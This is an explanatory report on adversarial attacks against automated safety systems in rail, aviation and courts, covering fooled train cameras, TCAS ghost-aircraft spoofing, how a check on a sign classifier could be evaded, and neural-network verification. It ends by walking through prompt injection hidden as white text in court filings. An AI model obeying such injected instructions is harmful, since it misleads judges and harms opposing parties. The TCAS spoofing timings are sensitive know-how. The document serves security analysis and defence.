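In 2009 two trains collided on the Red Line of Washington's Metro, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed a maintenance problem in the automated signalling system that keeps trains apart. Metro then turned off the trains' automatic driving features and did not restore them on the Red Line until 2024, although its chief executive says they had nothing to do with the crash. An attacker who wanted people to distrust an automated railway might similarly get a working system switched off for years.

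### What changes on open lines

Most railways have level crossings, open platforms and long stretches of track that anyone can walk onto. A driverless train on such a line has to recognise people, vehicles, fallen trees and sometimes signals, so the weaknesses of image recognition affect railway safety.

In 2026 Siemens Mobility and the railway company Deutsche Bahn demonstrated a driverless train on an open network in Germany, as part of the AutomatedTrain research project. After a start command, a Mireo train carried out its own checks, left the depot and drove to the station where its journey was due to begin. It detected obstacles on the way and later parked itself. The train combined automatic driving with the European Train Control System (ETCS), a signalling standard for sending trains permission to move. It also used a digital map, precise positioning and sensors that monitored its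 surroundings. The train is designed to enter a safe state if a fault occurs.

A successful run shows that the parts can work together. It provides much less evidence of how often they fail, and approval for passenger service depends on that failure rate. The partners plan to use the results for technical standards first and for authorisation later.

Reading signals from a distance is one of the harder tasks. H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, note that British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before they pass it. At 125 mph (about 200 km/h), that is 220 to 440 metres. They took high-resolution pictures of green signals from 400 metres and gave them to a model trained on OSDaR23, a public set of German railway recordings, but it produced no valid detection. They call this a minimal check, and the recordings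 emphasise obstacles and tracks rather than distant signals, so a model trained for the purpose might do better. They also argue that pictures alone are not enough, because drivers rely on their knowledge of the route and on contact with signallers.

Bätz and colleagues, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, built RAIL-BENCH, published in April 2026, because railways lacked the shared tests that developers of self-driving cars have used for years. They chose 2,500 pictures taken from the front of trains for detecting objects and rails. They used 1,500 for training and 500 for adjusting the models, and kept the correct answers for the last 500 secret.

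The table gives the results of DINO-DETR, the best object detector tested, before and after extra training on the railway pictures. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false reports. A reported box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

| Object | General training only | With railway training |
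|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Pole for overhead wires | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

Training on railway pictures improved every score, even for people and road vehicles, which the general pictures already included. Signals remained difficult to detect. On a stricter measure that averages results over several degrees of overlap, the same detector scored 39.6 on easy objects and 20.8 on hard ones. The difficulty grade depends on how large an object appears and how much of it is hidden.

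The models were somewhat better at finding the rails. The most accurate one scored 66.5 with a tolerance of a fifth of the track's width, roughly 32 centimetres, and 51.9 with a tolerance of about 5 centimetres.

RailSem19, an older public training dataset, tends to label the whole area between the rails as track, including any plants growing there. One model trained on it scored only 16.7 out of 100 for vegetation in the track bed, but reached 60.3 after training on pictures in which people had marked those plants.

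These scores come from single pictures and standard research models. A real train should do better, because it can compare successive pictures and combine cameras with other sensors. But nobody was trying to mislead the models in these tests, and their scores were still lower than the normal scores of image recognition systems that attackers have already fooled.

### How far ahead a train must see

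A car driver who sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead can usually stop. A fast train can't, because steel wheels on steel rails have much less grip. The braking distance d depends on the speed v and the deceleration a:

d = v² / 2a

Suppose a train slows by 0.8 metres per second every second. From 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, it needs about 1,230 metres to stop (44.4² / 1.6). From 300 km/h, the top speed of Taiwan's high-speed trains, it would need more than 4.3 kilometres.

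*SynRailObs* (Guo and Rambach, 2025) cites a method that can detect obstacles up to 500 metres away using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A train that relied on it would have to be able to stop within 500 metres, which the formula gives as a maximum speed of √(2 × 0.8 × 500), or 28.3 metres per second (about 100 km/h). If the system took two seconds to decide, the limit would fall to about 96 km/h.

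Cameras may have a much shorter range. Guo and Rambach tested their cameras at an 80-metre site in Chengdu, China. Detection scores fell from about 70 out of 100 for obstacles within 15 metres to about 40 at around 75 metres, where many obstacles were smaller than 20 pixels. A train that could detect obstacles only within 75 metres would have to stay below 40 km/h. The best model's score also fell from 63.7 in normal conditions to 34.1 in the dark.

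Combining many pictures helped a great deal. When Guo and Rambach took ten pictures a second from 15-second videos and used the majority result, every model was right more than 92% of the time. An attacker would have to fool the model on most of those pictures. But a train at 160 km/h covers almost 670 metres in 15 seconds, so it cannot wait that long for a result.

Human drivers face the same limit. They can run at speeds too high to stop within the distance they can see because the signalling system keeps other trains away and warns them early of a red signal. They get no such warning of a fallen tree, so they sometimes hit one.

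This reduces what an attacker can gain by blinding a fast train's cameras. If a train at 160 km/h sees an obstacle 500 metres away and brakes, it is still doing about 123 km/h when it reaches it. Hiding the obstacle would raise the speed of the collision to 160 km/h, but the train would have hit it anyway. At 60 km/h the train could stop in about 175 metres, so hiding a person or a car could cause a collision that braking would have prevented. By this reasoning, the cameras matter most in depots and stations and on slow lines. On fast lines, a forged signalling message could do far more harm than fooling the cameras.

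### Invented and hidden obstacles

An attacker could make a train's cameras report an obstacle that does not exist, and the train would stop. The attacker could also hide a real obstacle from the cameras, and the train might hit it.

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the designer decides how high the score must be before the train reacts. Lowering this threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle but easier to fake one. Since a stopped train is usually safe, designers can set the threshold low so that the train brakes even when the detector is unsure.

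Braking at every reported obstacle can cause frequent false stops, though. If a detector read ten pictures a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one out of 100,000, the train would make a false stop about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes. To avoid this, designers can require several pictures in a row, or two kinds of sensor, to agree. An attacker who wants to fake an obstacle must then fool all of them. For instance, a life-size picture of a person may fool a camera, but lidar would show that it is flat. However, if both sensors must agree before the train brakes, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling only one.

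Stopping also has drawbacks. The trains behind have to stop as well, and passengers stuck between stations may climb down onto the track. A burning train should normally leave a tunnel before it stops. In Taiwan, the stops delayed each train by an average of 12 minutes, and a false obstacle on a quiet line might cause a similar delay.

Neither attack is likely to be the easiest option, as with the stop signs that Gilmer and colleagues discussed. Someone who can reach the track can stop a train with a real object. To cause a collision by fooling the cameras, an attacker would need an obstacle on the line, a way to hide it from every sensor, and a train slow enough that it would otherwise have stopped in time. Attacks on perception therefore deserve most attention when they work from outside the railway fence or can be repeated at many places.

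### A traffic-light attack on the road

An experiment shows how a printed pattern can affect a self-driving car. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed adversarial patches directly under traffic lights to make a detector report red as green. They had white-box access to the detector.

They first used a portable traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. A patch 45 centimetres wide could not suppress the red light as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres performed about equally well. Results on a computer did not always carry over to print. One version turned red to green in digital pictures, but the printed copy only made the detector miss the red light.

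They then tested patches of 40, 60 and 80 centimetres on a self-driving research car, based on an Audi Q5, in a closed test area. The largest worked best. Under cloud, the patches sometimes changed the colour the system detected, but under a bright, clear sky they never did and barely reduced its confidence. In the successful runs, the car kept its speed and drove on towards the red light as if it were green.

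As the car got closer to the light, the system sometimes identified the colour correctly and then got it wrong again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres the system always recognised red, but by then the car could not stop before the line and came to rest in the intersection. Pavlitska and colleagues do not give a success rate for these drives. They call the colour change reliable at medium distances but inconsistent in cloudy weather, and these two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

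The complete system was much harder to fool than a single detector, because the car's other equipment blocked several variants of the attack. A stored map gave the traffic lights' positions, so the system ignored lights that appeared in the wrong place. If a known light seemed to vanish, the system recorded its state as unknown. Where several lights applied to the same lane, a patch under one of them had no effect because the car relied on the others.

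Much of this does not apply to trains. The car was between 1 and 7 metres from the light, whereas a fast train may need to read a signal from 400 metres. At that distance, with the same lens, a patch would have to be about 46 metres wide to look as large as an 80-centimetre patch does from 7 metres. A telephoto lens would allow a smaller patch, but weather, vibration and haze would still blur fine patterns. Many trains also receive their permission to move through ETCS or a similar system, and a camera that misreads a lineside signal should not be able to override that permission.

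Other differences favour the attacker. Trains pass the same places every day, so someone could design a patch for one signal and one angle. A line often has a single signal for each track, without the duplicates that protected the car. A late correction also helps a train much less. The car recognised red within 2 metres and overran the line by a short distance, but a train that corrected itself that late at 60 km/h would run about 170 metres past the signal.

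### A monitor that checks the AI's answer

A railway has to show that safety equipment works before using it. This is difficult with a neural network because nobody can read the rules it follows. The EU AI Act leaves rail safety equipment mainly to rail law. However, H and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the existing European rail standards contain no concrete method for approving machine learning in train control.

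In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) suggest checking a neural network's answers with a simpler program instead of proving the network itself correct. Their example comes from shunting, in which trains move slowly around a yard. The German signs Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7 look alike, but Sh0 means stop and the other two allow a train to pass, so falsely reporting Sh1 or Wn7 could send a train onto an occupied track.

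The check works as follows:

1. The neural network finds a sign in the camera picture and names its type.
2. It sends the monitor a "certificate" that contains the picture, the type of sign, and a box showing where the sign is.
3. The monitor cuts out the box, turns it grey and traces the outlines of the shapes inside. It discards shapes that are much too large or too small.
4. It looks for two separate shapes with similar areas and angles, because each of these signs contains two matching half-circles.
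5. It compares their angle with the one expected for that sign, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. The prototype allows an error of 18 degrees.
6. If everything fits, the monitor accepts the report. Otherwise it rejects it.

The monitor contains no learned weights. Engineers can write down exactly what it should accept, and they may eventually be able to prove that the program does so. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet done this for their prototype.

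They tested it with three sizes of a detector called YOLOv8. Few suitable pictures existed, so they pasted altered images of signs onto scenes filmed from trains. This produced 28,283 pictures with 43,638 signs.

| Detector | False reports without monitor | False reports with monitor | Share of signs found without monitor | Share of signs found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
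| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The monitor removed nearly every false report and took only about 0.7 milliseconds per check. With the small detector, however, it also rejected 3,959 signs that the network had found and named correctly, about 15% of the network's correct answers. If a rejected sign meant stop, the train could lose a correct warning. The control system would therefore have to treat a rejection as a reason to slow down or stop, which could cause many unnecessary stops in a busy yard.

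Something that only resembles a sign can also be accepted as one. One of the remaining false reports concerned an image that met all the conditions for Sh0 but was not an Sh0 sign. Stricter tolerances would have caught it but would also have rejected more real signs. The test also did not cover which signs apply to the train's own track, so a correct reading of a neighbouring track's signal would pass.

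Roßbach and Leuschel did not test deliberate attacks. The monitor would probably reject many adversarial patches, since a pattern designed to activate a neural network is unlikely to contain two half-circles at the right angle. An attacker who knew the rules could add the half-circles, or simply put up a convincing copy of the sign, which the network would classify correctly and the monitor would accept.

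The monitor offers no protection against a missed sign. It checks only what the network detects, so if the network misses a stop sign, the monitor has no certificate to check. Even the best of the three detectors missed 39% of the signs before the monitor rejected any. Roßbach and Leuschel leave this problem to other measures, such as more systematic testing. In the meantime, requiring positive permission to move can make a train safer, because a missing sign then keeps it where it is.

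## Aircraft: collision avoidance and camera-guided landing and taxiing

If equipment fails on a train, stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft has to stay in the air until the crew can reach a runway and land, which may take a few minutes or several hours. Aviation therefore relies on independent layers of protection. Controllers keep aircraft apart, and pilots watch for other aircraft. If both fail, a radio system on board warns the crew and gives instructions for avoiding a collision.

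### How aircraft avoid each other

The radio system is called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and almost every commercial aircraft has to carry it. It uses transponders, which are radios that automatically reply to requests from other radios, and works without controllers or ground radar.

Each transponder regularly broadcasts its aircraft's address. When the TCAS on another aircraft receives the address, it sends a question and times the answer. A transponder must answer 128 microseconds after the question reaches it, so the rest of the delay is the time the signals spent travelling. That gives the distance R:

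R = (c / 2) × (ΔT − 128 µs)

Here ΔT is the time from question to answer and c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If the answer arrives after 148 microseconds, the signal spent 20 of them travelling, so the other aircraft is 3 kilometres away. The other aircraft also reports its altitude, and TCAS roughly estimates that aircraft's direction from the angle at which the signal arrives.

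When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The resolution advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that their manoeuvres do not conflict. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS gives only traffic advisories.

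Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. Some modern airliners can carry out the advisory automatically.

TCAS follows written rules and contains no machine learning. An attack on it, like the false alarm on Taiwan's railway, corrupts the messages the system receives. A machine-learning system that relied on the same messages would have the same weakness.

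### Ghost aircraft in the laboratory

A transponder's reply contains nothing that proves who sent it, so anyone with a suitable radio can try to send replies for an aircraft that does not exist, often called a ghost.

For years the distance measurement made this too difficult. Suppose an attacker on the ground is 3 kilometres from an airliner and wants a ghost to appear 300 metres from it. The signals' round trip to the attacker takes 20 microseconds, but it would take only 2 to an aircraft 300 metres away. The attacker must therefore answer 18 microseconds early, after 110 microseconds instead of 128. Earlier attempts with general-purpose radio software were much too slow.

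*On a Collision Course* (2024) described the first attack that worked on real equipment. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues wrote their own radio software and ran it on a desktop computer set up so that other tasks could not interrupt it. They assumed an attacker with about $10,000 of hardware. They tested the attack on a certified set of Garmin equipment with its antennas in a shielded box. No aircraft flew; a simulator supplied altitude and speed readings as if the equipment were in flight.

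When the system had to answer after 80 microseconds, about 45% of its answers were on time, and at 100 microseconds nearly all were. Each microsecond gained makes the ghost appear 150 metres closer, so answering at 100 microseconds instead of 128 makes it appear 4.2 kilometres closer. An attacker 4.2 kilometres away could therefore make a ghost appear in the same place as the target. In 200 trials with a ghost at a fixed short distance, a traffic advisory took up to 10 seconds to appear and a resolution advisory up to 20.

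An aircraft at 950 km/h covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, and Longo and colleagues estimate about an 80% chance of causing a resolution advisory in that time. But airliners usually fly that fast only at cruising altitude, and an attacker on the ground could not place a ghost very close to an aircraft 10 kilometres up. Aircraft near airports fly lower and slower. At 460 km/h, an aircraft takes 33 seconds to cover the same distance, longer than the slowest alert took in the tests.

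The attacker can also influence the instructions TCAS gives the pilots. If the target is flying level, a ghost above it causes an order to descend and a ghost below it causes an order to climb. The attacker can also join the radio negotiation by pretending that the ghost has TCAS. If the two systems' instructions conflict, the one with the higher address gives way, so the attacker assigns the ghost an address one lower than the target's.

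A simpler attack turns resolution advisories off. Ground stations can send a command that makes TCAS less sensitive, which controllers might want where aircraft approach parallel runways. TCAS does not check who sent the command. In the tests, a forged command worked as soon as the equipment received it. Its effect lasts for 240 seconds unless the attacker repeats it, so one transmitter could affect many aircraft with occasional messages.

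| Attack | What the attacker imitates | Effect in the cockpit | Fix listed in the US advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| False traffic advisory | A nearby aircraft | A warning to look for traffic | None |
| False resolution advisory | An aircraft about to collide | An order to climb, descend or level off | None |
| Advisories turned off | A ground station | Traffic advisories only | A newer transponder, or ACAS X |

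Attacks that create a ghost aircraft can cause a sudden manoeuvre when there is no real danger of collision. Turning the advisories off harms someone only if another safeguard fails while they are off.

The shielded box kept other radio traffic off the frequency. Outside it, attackers would have to pick out the target's queries from those of every other aircraft nearby. They would also need a powerful transmitter with a clear line to the target, and they would have to know the aircraft's position and whether it was climbing or descending. Public flight-tracking websites provide some of this information.

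A false order could move an aircraft hundreds of feet. Longo and colleagues cite a simulation of attacks on ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, in which between 44% and 79% of attacks succeeded and aircraft deviated by 590 feet on average. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, so that deviation could use up more than half the gap. The other aircraft's TCAS would still have a chance to react.

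### The US advisory and the available fixes

On 21 January 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a warning titled *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025). It lists the ghost attacks and the forged ground order as separate vulnerabilities and uses two severity scales, both from 0 to 10. On the older scale, the ghost attacks score 6.1 and the forged order scores 8.2, partly because the forged order is much easier to carry out.

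It is also easier to fix. Airlines can replace the transponder with one that meets a newer standard, or move to ACAS X, which does not use the setting that the attacker changes. Longo and colleagues did not expect ACAS X to enter service until the 2030s, and thought TCAS would remain in use for decades after that.

The advisory lists no fix for ghosts. The obvious one would be to make transponders prove their identity cryptographically, but every aircraft would need new equipment. Until all of them had it, TCAS would still have to accept unsigned answers, because ignoring an aircraft without the equipment could cause a collision. An attacker could therefore pretend to be one of those aircraft.

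Longo and colleagues prefer checks that an aircraft can make on its own, even if no other aircraft makes them. An antenna could measure whether a signal comes from above or below, which would expose a ghost whose reported position is above the aircraft but whose signal comes from the ground. The system could also compare the ghost's reported approach speed with the Doppler effect, the small change in a signal's frequency when its sender moves closer or further away.

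CISA concluded that both attacks were possible in a laboratory but unlikely outside one. Less than six weeks later, airliners landing in Washington began receiving warnings about an aircraft nobody could see.

### False alerts over Washington

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received false TCAS alerts for about three hours. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), in a letter co-written with the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, counted ten resolution advisories. Three aircraft broke off their landings. According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed the radio signals and traced the alerts to equipment that the Secret Service was using against drones. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, but found that the Secret Service had used it outside the agreed limits and switched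 it on without announcing it.

Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, that the acting head of the FAA also confirmed Senator Ted Cruz's account blaming tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. Cruz said the FAA had warned both against using that frequency band.

In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) think the alerts look more like a ghost attack than simple interference. They examined recordings of radio calls and 110 messages that the affected aircraft had broadcast automatically. Eight aircraft reported resolution advisories. Nearly all the messages put the intruder at 2,300 feet, and its median distance was 370 metres. Pilots looked for it but saw nothing, and controllers saw nothing on radar.

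If the intruder had been a fixed transmitter answering at the normal time, circles drawn around the aircraft at the reported distances should have met at its position, but they did not. Longo and colleagues therefore considered a transmitter on the ground that answered early and so appeared to follow each aircraft. The intruder had answered like an older transponder without an individual address. These transponders wait only 3 microseconds before they answer, compared with 128 for the newer kind, which leaves less time to answer early.

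The team found that an attacker can gain time by answering a TCAS query before it is complete. TCAS queries older transponders with a pair of pulses, spaced 8 microseconds apart to request the aircraft's identity or 21 microseconds apart to request its altitude. An attacker who detects no second pulse after 8 microseconds can assume the query is for altitude and answer at once. In theory this gains 16 microseconds, which would make the ghost appear 2.4 kilometres closer. The team's device gained 12.85 microseconds and made the ghost appear about 1.9 kilometres closer, again in a shielded enclosure.

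They also estimated the transmitter's position from the aircraft's own messages. The most likely spot was about 890 metres from the centre of a restricted zone near the approach path. The zone itself scored 94.1%, which is its likelihood relative to that spot, not the probability that the transmitter was in the zone.

Longo and colleagues call the event a cyberattack, but their evidence fits the official explanation at least as well. Secret Service equipment in or near a restricted zone would be in the right place to cause it, and Longo and colleagues suggest that anti-drone equipment might create ghosts to keep aircraft away. They also mention that a hostile state could choose the same place to cast suspicion on the government, but have no evidence that one did. The FAA's signal analysis and the confirmation by its acting head make government equipment the more likely source.

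Either way, false resolution advisories reached airliners in flight and made some of them abandon their landings. This weakens the claim that such events happen only in the laboratory, although nobody has shown that the false advisories were deliberate.

The location method may be more useful than the argument about blame. The method narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert, after only two aircraft had encountered the ghost. The alerts continued for another two hours.

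### What pilots and independent systems add

A pilot who receives an order to descend usually has no time to check whether the other aircraft exists. Checking first might avoid an unnecessary manoeuvre, but if the warning is real, it could use up the seconds needed to avoid a collision. The rule that pilots obey at once makes sense for preventing accidental collisions, but it also lets an attacker who fakes a warning influence the aircraft's path.

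Pilots still limit the harm because they can see the ground, know what the controller has told nearby aircraft to do, and can break off a landing and try again. In Washington, several crews had to make another approach, and no aircraft collided.

Independent warnings matter because the other layers sometimes fail. On 4 August 2026, an Envoy Air jet took off from the same airport just as the US president's helicopter left the White House. Controllers had not heard the helicopter's calls, according to CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard*. The jet's crew never saw the helicopter, but their collision avoidance system gave them a traffic warning. At their closest, the two aircraft were about 0.8 miles apart horizontally and 700 feet vertically.

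TCAS can't prevent every collision, even when nobody interferes with it. In January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS had warned of traffic 19 seconds earlier, according to New York magazine's *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (2025). The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS to tell the pilots to climb or descend.

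After that crash, a crew that received a false alert had good reason to take it seriously. But after a long series of false alerts, pilots may come to expect them and hesitate when the other aircraft is real.

### ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system made of neural networks

A drone has no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft, so it relies more on its collision avoidance system. ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated a table that gives the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds and directions. The table took up a lot of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its advice.

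Each network has 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than a typical image model. It receives the speed and direction of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and either reports that the drone is clear of conflict or advises a turn. A table can be checked entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for situations between the entries, for which nobody has written down the right answer.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a method for proving what such networks can and cannot do, and tried it on an early prototype of the 45 networks. For some of them they proved that:

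- the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away;
- it never does so if the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course;
- for certain inputs, small changes do not alter the advice.

These proofs cover every input within the stated limits. An ordinary test, however large, covers only the inputs that someone tries.

### A proof with two neurons

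A step inside each neuron, called a ReLU, causes the difficulty. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Equations with only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers are easy to solve, but a ReLU can behave in two ways, and which one applies is not known in advance.

A simple network has one input x, two neurons A and B, and one output y. Neuron A receives x and neuron B receives −x. Each neuron passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with 0, and y is A minus B. If x is 0.6, A gives 0.6 and B gives 0, so y is 0.6. If x is −0.6, A gives 0 and B gives 0.6, so y is −0.6. The output therefore always equals the input. Katz and colleagues explain their method with a two-neuron network that has the same property.

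Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never reaches 1.5 while x stays between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a counterexample:

1. It treats the number that enters each neuron and the number that leaves it as separate unknowns, and for the moment ignores the ReLU that connects them.
2. It finds values that satisfy everything else. For example, x is 0, A's output is 1.5, B's output is 0, and y is therefore 1.5.
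3. It checks the ReLUs. The number entering A is 0, so A's output cannot be 1.5.
4. It tries to repair this by raising the number that enters A to 1.5. That would require x to be 1.5, which is above the limit.
5. If it can't settle the question with repairs, it considers both ways A could behave. If A passes its input on, its output is at most 1. If A gives zero, its output is 0. B's output is never negative and the network subtracts it, so y cannot exceed 1 in either case.

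No counterexample exists, so the property is proved. If one existed, Reluplex would return it, giving the engineer a specific input to investigate.

Considering both cases for every neuron is hopeless in a larger network, since 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex considers both cases only when its repairs fail. The worst case is still very slow, but Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the neurons during the search, which made proofs possible for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

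### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not cover where the network's inputs come from. If an attacker creates a ghost aircraft 300 metres away on a collision course, the network does not report "clear of conflict", and the drone turns to avoid the ghost. No property of the network has failed, because its advice is right for the situation the false data describes.

It would be worse if an attacker could make a real aircraft appear far away, because the network would then output "clear of conflict", as it has been proved to do for distant aircraft. The proof that small input changes do not alter the advice also offers little protection, since a ghost aircraft changes the reported distance by kilometres.

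The proofs are still useful because they rule out some mistakes by the network itself, so a developer knows the remaining risk lies elsewhere. To deal with false data, the drone needs checks like those Longo and colleagues suggested for TCAS, or a separate sensor such as a camera or radar.

The proofs also cover only one piece of advice at a time. In flight, each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next input, so a network could give acceptable advice at every step and still steer the aircraft into danger over half a minute.

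### Steering a simulated aircraft off its line

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) studied that problem with an aircraft that steers itself on the ground in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Two of the three had also worked on Reluplex.

The simulated Cessna taxied at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A camera on its right wing took one picture a second. The software shrank each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a network with 32 ReLUs turned the 128 brightness values into a rudder command. In 400 runs without any disturbance, under four kinds of cloud and starting up to 5 metres from the centre line, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the line after 20 seconds.

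The researchers then searched for small changes to the pictures that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres off the line. For each picture, a proof tool called Marabou found the change that would push the steering furthest to one side without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. A search program then chose which way to push at each second. It tried many sequences in the simulator and favoured those that led to failure with small changes, because the researchers assumed that small disturbances are more likely.

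| Largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Did the search take the aircraft 10 metres off the line? | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 |
| 0.029 | Yes | 24 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The changes added up from picture to picture and sent the aircraft off the line after 26 seconds, during which it travelled about 130 metres. With a limit of 0.040, this took only 11 seconds.

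The search found no failing sequence at a limit of 0.027, but a longer search might find one, so the sharp boundary between 0.027 and 0.028 is not a guarantee.

The necessary change was about four times as large as the one that made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. One reason may be that this network has only 128 pixels for an attacker to alter, so fewer tiny changes can add up. Julian and colleagues had shrunk the pictures partly hoping to make the network more robust. The comparison is only rough because the experiments differ in many other ways.

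The experiment also allowed much more control over the images than someone beside a runway would have. It altered the shrunken pictures directly, recalculated the changes every second, and relied on complete knowledge of the network. An attacker with paint would have to choose in advance one pattern that worked from many positions. Julian and colleagues mainly wanted to find weaknesses that skid marks, puddles or paint spots might also expose, and a worst-case search is reasonable for that purpose.

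A taxiing aircraft has a safe state, because it can stop. An independent position sensor could detect the aircraft drifting from the line and trigger the brakes well before it was 10 metres off.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tried to prove, for the same taxiing problem, that the aircraft would stay on the runway and return to its centre. Nobody can list every picture a camera might take, so the approach uses a model that generates runway pictures. The result depends on how well that model represents reality. If the model never generates a puddle or a painted pattern, the proof does not cover them.

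### Cameras during landing

A camera that guides a landing has to find the runway from much further away. Many instrument approaches require the crew to see the runway or its lights by the time the aircraft is roughly 60 metres above the ground. At that height, an aircraft descending at the typical angle of 3 degrees is still about 1.1 kilometres from touchdown.

This makes a painted attack difficult. From such a shallow angle, a pattern on the ground looks squashed to about a twentieth of its length, so it would have to be 38 metres long to look 2 metres tall. An upright screen would avoid this, but airport staff would have good reason to remove one near a runway. An attacker with access to the aircraft's computer could change every pixel, as in the taxiing experiment, but could probably also change the steering command directly.

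The consequences of a camera error depend on when it happens. If the camera loses the runway early in the approach, the pilots can add power, climb away and try again. This uses fuel and takes a few minutes, so they cannot repeat it indefinitely. An error of a few metres just before touchdown leaves almost no time to correct it. A false runway position is therefore more dangerous than a missing one, provided that the system reports when it has lost sight of the runway.

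A second source of guidance can expose a false position. Many airports have an instrument landing system, which sends radio beams along the correct path. If the camera and the beams disagree, the crew can abandon the approach without knowing which is wrong. The check is much weaker if both sources of guidance depend on the same satellite position, for example because the camera software uses it to decide where to look for the runway.

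### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak signals. An attacker can jam the receiver by drowning out these signals, or spoof it by sending imitation signals that produce a wrong position. Jamming usually makes the receiver report a fault, but spoofing can be harder to notice because the receiver may continue to show a plausible position.

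Crews can check the satellite position against the aircraft's inertial system, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation and needs no outside signal. The inertial system slowly drifts, so it is most useful soon after the position was last known to be correct. If the aircraft's computer has already used false satellite positions to correct the inertial system, the two may agree and both be wrong. Crews can also use radio beacons on the ground or ask a controller where radar shows the aircraft.

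TCAS has some protection against false satellite positions because it measures the distance to other aircraft from the delay of their replies, which a false position does not change. A ghost attack does not move the aircraft's own position on the map, so an attacker would have to combine it with a false satellite position to give the crew a consistent false picture.

### Rules for learned systems and information security

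Makers of aircraft software normally have to show which written requirement each part of a program fulfils, and test that it does. This works poorly for a neural network, whose weights do not correspond to separate requirements. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can cover some properties of a small network with a few meaningful inputs. They are much harder to use for networks that process camera images, where even the requirement "recognise a runway" has no precise definition in terms of pixels.

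The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Separate European rules, Part-IS, require aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety. These rules apply whether or not a system contains AI, so they are also relevant to the attacks on TCAS, which exploit a weakness in its radio messages.

But good security at one company cannot remove that weakness. Longo and colleagues reported their results to manufacturers, who accepted that the attacks worked but saw no need to act themselves, because any equipment that follows the TCAS standard is vulnerable. EASA met the researchers and said it would take their findings into account in future decisions.

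## Courts: hidden instructions in filings and manipulated risk scores

A judge usually has far more time than a pilot to check a computer's output, and the losing side can often appeal. But courts have to accept documents from people who want to win, so anyone with a case can put text in front of a court's AI system. In 2026, several Brazilian lawyers and an American plaintiff tried to influence such systems by hiding instructions in their filings. Some courts also use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail, and defendants, officials and software companies can all manipulate these scores.

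### How a filing can carry an instruction

Court staff may ask a language model to summarise a filing, list its claims or draft a decision. The model then processes text written by one of the parties, who can add a prompt injection to it:

1. A lawyer files a PDF. The file stores each character along with its font, size, colour and position on the page.
2. The judge's computer draws the page. White characters on a white page leave only a blank space.
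3. The court's software extracts the text for the model. It usually keeps the characters and drops the colours, so the white text comes out the same as the black text.
4. The software adds the court's own request, such as a summary of the claims, and sends everything to the model as one stream of text.
5. The model calculates its answer from the whole stream. If a sentence in the filing is worded as an order, the model may follow it.

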